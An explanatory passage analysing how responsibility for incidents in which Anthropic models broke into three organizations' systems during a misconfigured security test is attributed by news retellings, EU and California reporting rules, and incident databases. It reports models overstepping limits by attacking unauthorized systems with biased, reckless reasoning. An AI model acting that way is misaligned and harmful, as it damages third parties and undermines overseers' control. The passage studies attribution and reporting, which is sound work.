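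Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over six weeks, though the list of acts hardly did. On July 30 it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cited both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behavior. The September assessment concentrates on those two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, but still holds that sealed test environments would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic is describing its own product and has an interest in what gets blamed, which is one reason METR's separate investigation matters.

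Shorter versions had to choose:

| Retelling | Where the blame goes | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* | The models | The open connection and the false instruction |
| SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* | A "rogue" model | That the model was carrying out an assigned attack |
| Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*: a misconfiguration "by a third-party evaluation partner" | The partner | Anthropic's part in the misunderstanding |

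The PBS headline correctly identifies the models as having carried out the break-ins, though it omits causes, as almost any headline must. The word "rogue" is more doubtful. The models attacked systems that nobody had authorized them to attack, but Anthropic found that they pursued only the exercise and that some tried to stop the task. Paganini's sentence comes closest to a who-did-what error, because it attributes to one company what Anthropic had described as a misunderstanding between two. The rest of Paganini's opening mentions the models' flawed reasoning.

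Nothing suggests that AI wrote any of these three lines, and people compress events in this way too. But a model that summarizes the news will have versions like these in its context, and a faithful summary of any one of them would name the same culprit.

Each version also suggests a different fix. Someone who blames the partner would replace it or inspect its work, while someone who blames the models would change their training. Anthropic did some of both and also changed its prompts. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. Someone who read only that a rogue model had hacked three companies would be unlikely to think of that change.

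### Reporting rules and incident databases

Regulators also need to know who or what caused an incident, and some rules depend on this. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system causes directly or indirectly. If a company's internal summary attributes its AI agent's actions to an engineer, the company may wrongly conclude that it has nothing to report.

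The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to describe the chain of events, as far as they can reconstruct it, and to analyze the root cause. Unlike a single field for the responsible party, a description of the chain of events can include Anthropic, Irregular and three models.

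California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short, plain description of what happened. It has no separate item for the cause or the responsible party, so both would have to go in the description, where a missing actor is easy to overlook.

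Public databases collect incidents mainly from news stories. The AI Incident Database has fields for each system's alleged developer, alleged deployer and allegedly harmed parties. The word "alleged" is a sensible precaution, but whoever fills in the fields may still have to choose which role to give each party. In the security tests, Anthropic developed and ran the models, while Irregular supplied the environment. Whether Irregular counts as a deployer depends on the definition, and a reader who sees only the completed field won't know that someone had to make that choice.

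The OECD runs a monitor in which a model writes part of each entry. Its entry on the same events, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), includes text marked as AI-generated that attributes the break-ins to a malfunction "due to misconfiguration of test environments". This was close to Anthropic's explanation in July, but by the day before the entry's date, Anthropic had added the two faults in the models' behavior to that explanation.

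The entry also states that the incidents led to "a temporary halt in AI training". Anthropic reported pausing security tests and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training environments, but not training as a whole. The entry attributes the action to the right company but greatly overstates its scope.

A more obvious mistake is in the field for the AI system's task, which reads "Event/anomaly detection". The models' task was to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Detecting unusual events is the job of a security monitor defending against such attacks. The page doesn't mark that field as AI-generated, so a person or a fixed rule may have filled it in.

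There seems to be no published accuracy figure for the monitor's AI-written text or for model-filled fields such as developer, deployer and harmed party. The OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views, but researchers who count incidents with such a database will usually work from the fields, not the articles behind them. A count of anomaly-detection failures based on those fields would wrongly include three break-ins by models that had not been given a detection task.
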